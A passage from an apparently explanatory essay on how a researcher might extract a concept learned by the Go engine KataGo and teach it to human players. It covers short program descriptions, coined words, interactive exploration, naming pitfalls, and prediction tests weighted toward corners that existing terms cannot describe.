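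Like the formula for C, the program has to be short, and the 12,000 characters that Press and Golubev allow are far too many. The researcher could set several limits, say 300, 1,000 and 3,000 characters, and see how accuracy changes. If the best program of 300 characters is right in 80 per cent of new corners, and the best of 3,000 in only 83, then a short description in existing terms covers most of the candidate, and the rest is hard to describe in those terms.

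Failure would be weaker evidence, partly because BinProp's rules forbid recursion, the usual way to program reading out a sequence of moves, and reject slow functions. C might be easy to describe as "the attachment works if you read it out", but a fast program could not check that. The language models may also be poor at Go. A useful second attempt would be to ask strong players to write descriptions and have a programmer turn them into tests.

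### A word with no definition

If no short description works, the researcher can still give C a name. Hewitt and colleagues' case for coining words does not require a definition, since people use many words they cannot define, such as sente.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, describe how this could work with language models. Researchers add a new word to a model's vocabulary, often for the model's version of a familiar idea. "Machine good", for example, would stand for what the model treats as a good answer, which may differ from what a person means by "good". People can then use the word when they talk to the model.

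They extend the idea to teaching chess, imagining a version of AlphaZero built on a language model that introduces a concept called super_chess_37. This tutor would keep track of what a player already knows. If the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, it would choose puzzles just beyond that level and answer the player's questions. Nobody in the work they describe has built such a tutor, and KataGo could not be one by itself because it cannot use language.

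A player could explore candidate concept C by setting up a corner and having the computer report whether C is active in KataGo there, then moving a stone and checking again. This is a better way to learn than studying a fixed set of examples, because a player who suspects that C depends on a second eye can add the eye and find out. A language model could discuss the results with the player, but it might invent a convincing reason that is false. The player could test that reason by changing the position and checking whether C is active.

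A name can mislead players if it uses a word that already has a meaning in Go. The professional who recognised C said that Black's stones "look heavier than they are", so the researcher might call it "false weight". But Go players use "heavy" for stones that are awkward to defend and too valuable to give up. Players who heard the new name would apply what they knew about heavy stones and might get some corners wrong. A meaningless name like C avoids this but is harder to remember.

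Kim and colleagues admit that teaching through conversation is difficult to evaluate. Each learner's questions change the lesson, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the experiment. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people for some tests and ending each conversation with a written summary. Testing with language models would help to find confusing lessons before professionals see them, but only tests with people can show that people can learn C. The researcher could compare several players' summaries of C to see whether they had come to the same idea.

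### Predicting where the concept applies

Players may feel that they understand C, and even discuss it fluently, but apply the word to different corners from those where C is active in the engine. The researcher can check this by asking them to predict whether C is active in corners they have not seen, without telling them the answers until the end. This test works however they learned C, so she can use it to compare teaching with examples, descriptions and the coined word.

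Overall accuracy can be misleading, though. Suppose that she tests players on 200 corners, and that the best short description of C is right in 160 of them and wrong in the other 40. One player has memorised the description. Another has learned C from examples and is right about three-quarters of the time in both groups:

| | 160 corners where the description is right | 40 corners where it is wrong | Total |
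|---|---|---|---|
| Player who applies the description | 160 | 0 | 160 (80%) |
| Player who learned from examples | 120 | 30 | 150 (75%) |

The first player has the higher total but knows only the part of C that existing terms can express. The second gets 30 of the 40 difficult corners right, where guessing would give about 20. Those 40 corners cover the part of C that existing terms can't express, so the test should give them the most weight.

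They might also contain the engine's mistakes. A player could learn to predict where KataGo misjudges large rings of stones and become worse at Go by following its recommended moves. The researcher should use a long search to check that C's distinctions gain points in the difficult corners too, and ask the players to choose moves there. Players who predict C correctly but play no better have learned to recognise it but not what to do about it. If they play better but can't predict C, they may have learned only that the attachment is often worth trying.

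She could then ask the second player to teach C to a colleague who has never seen KataGo's answers, using any words, diagrams or games he likes. If the colleague also gets around 30 of the 40 difficult corners right, people can pass C on without the engine.
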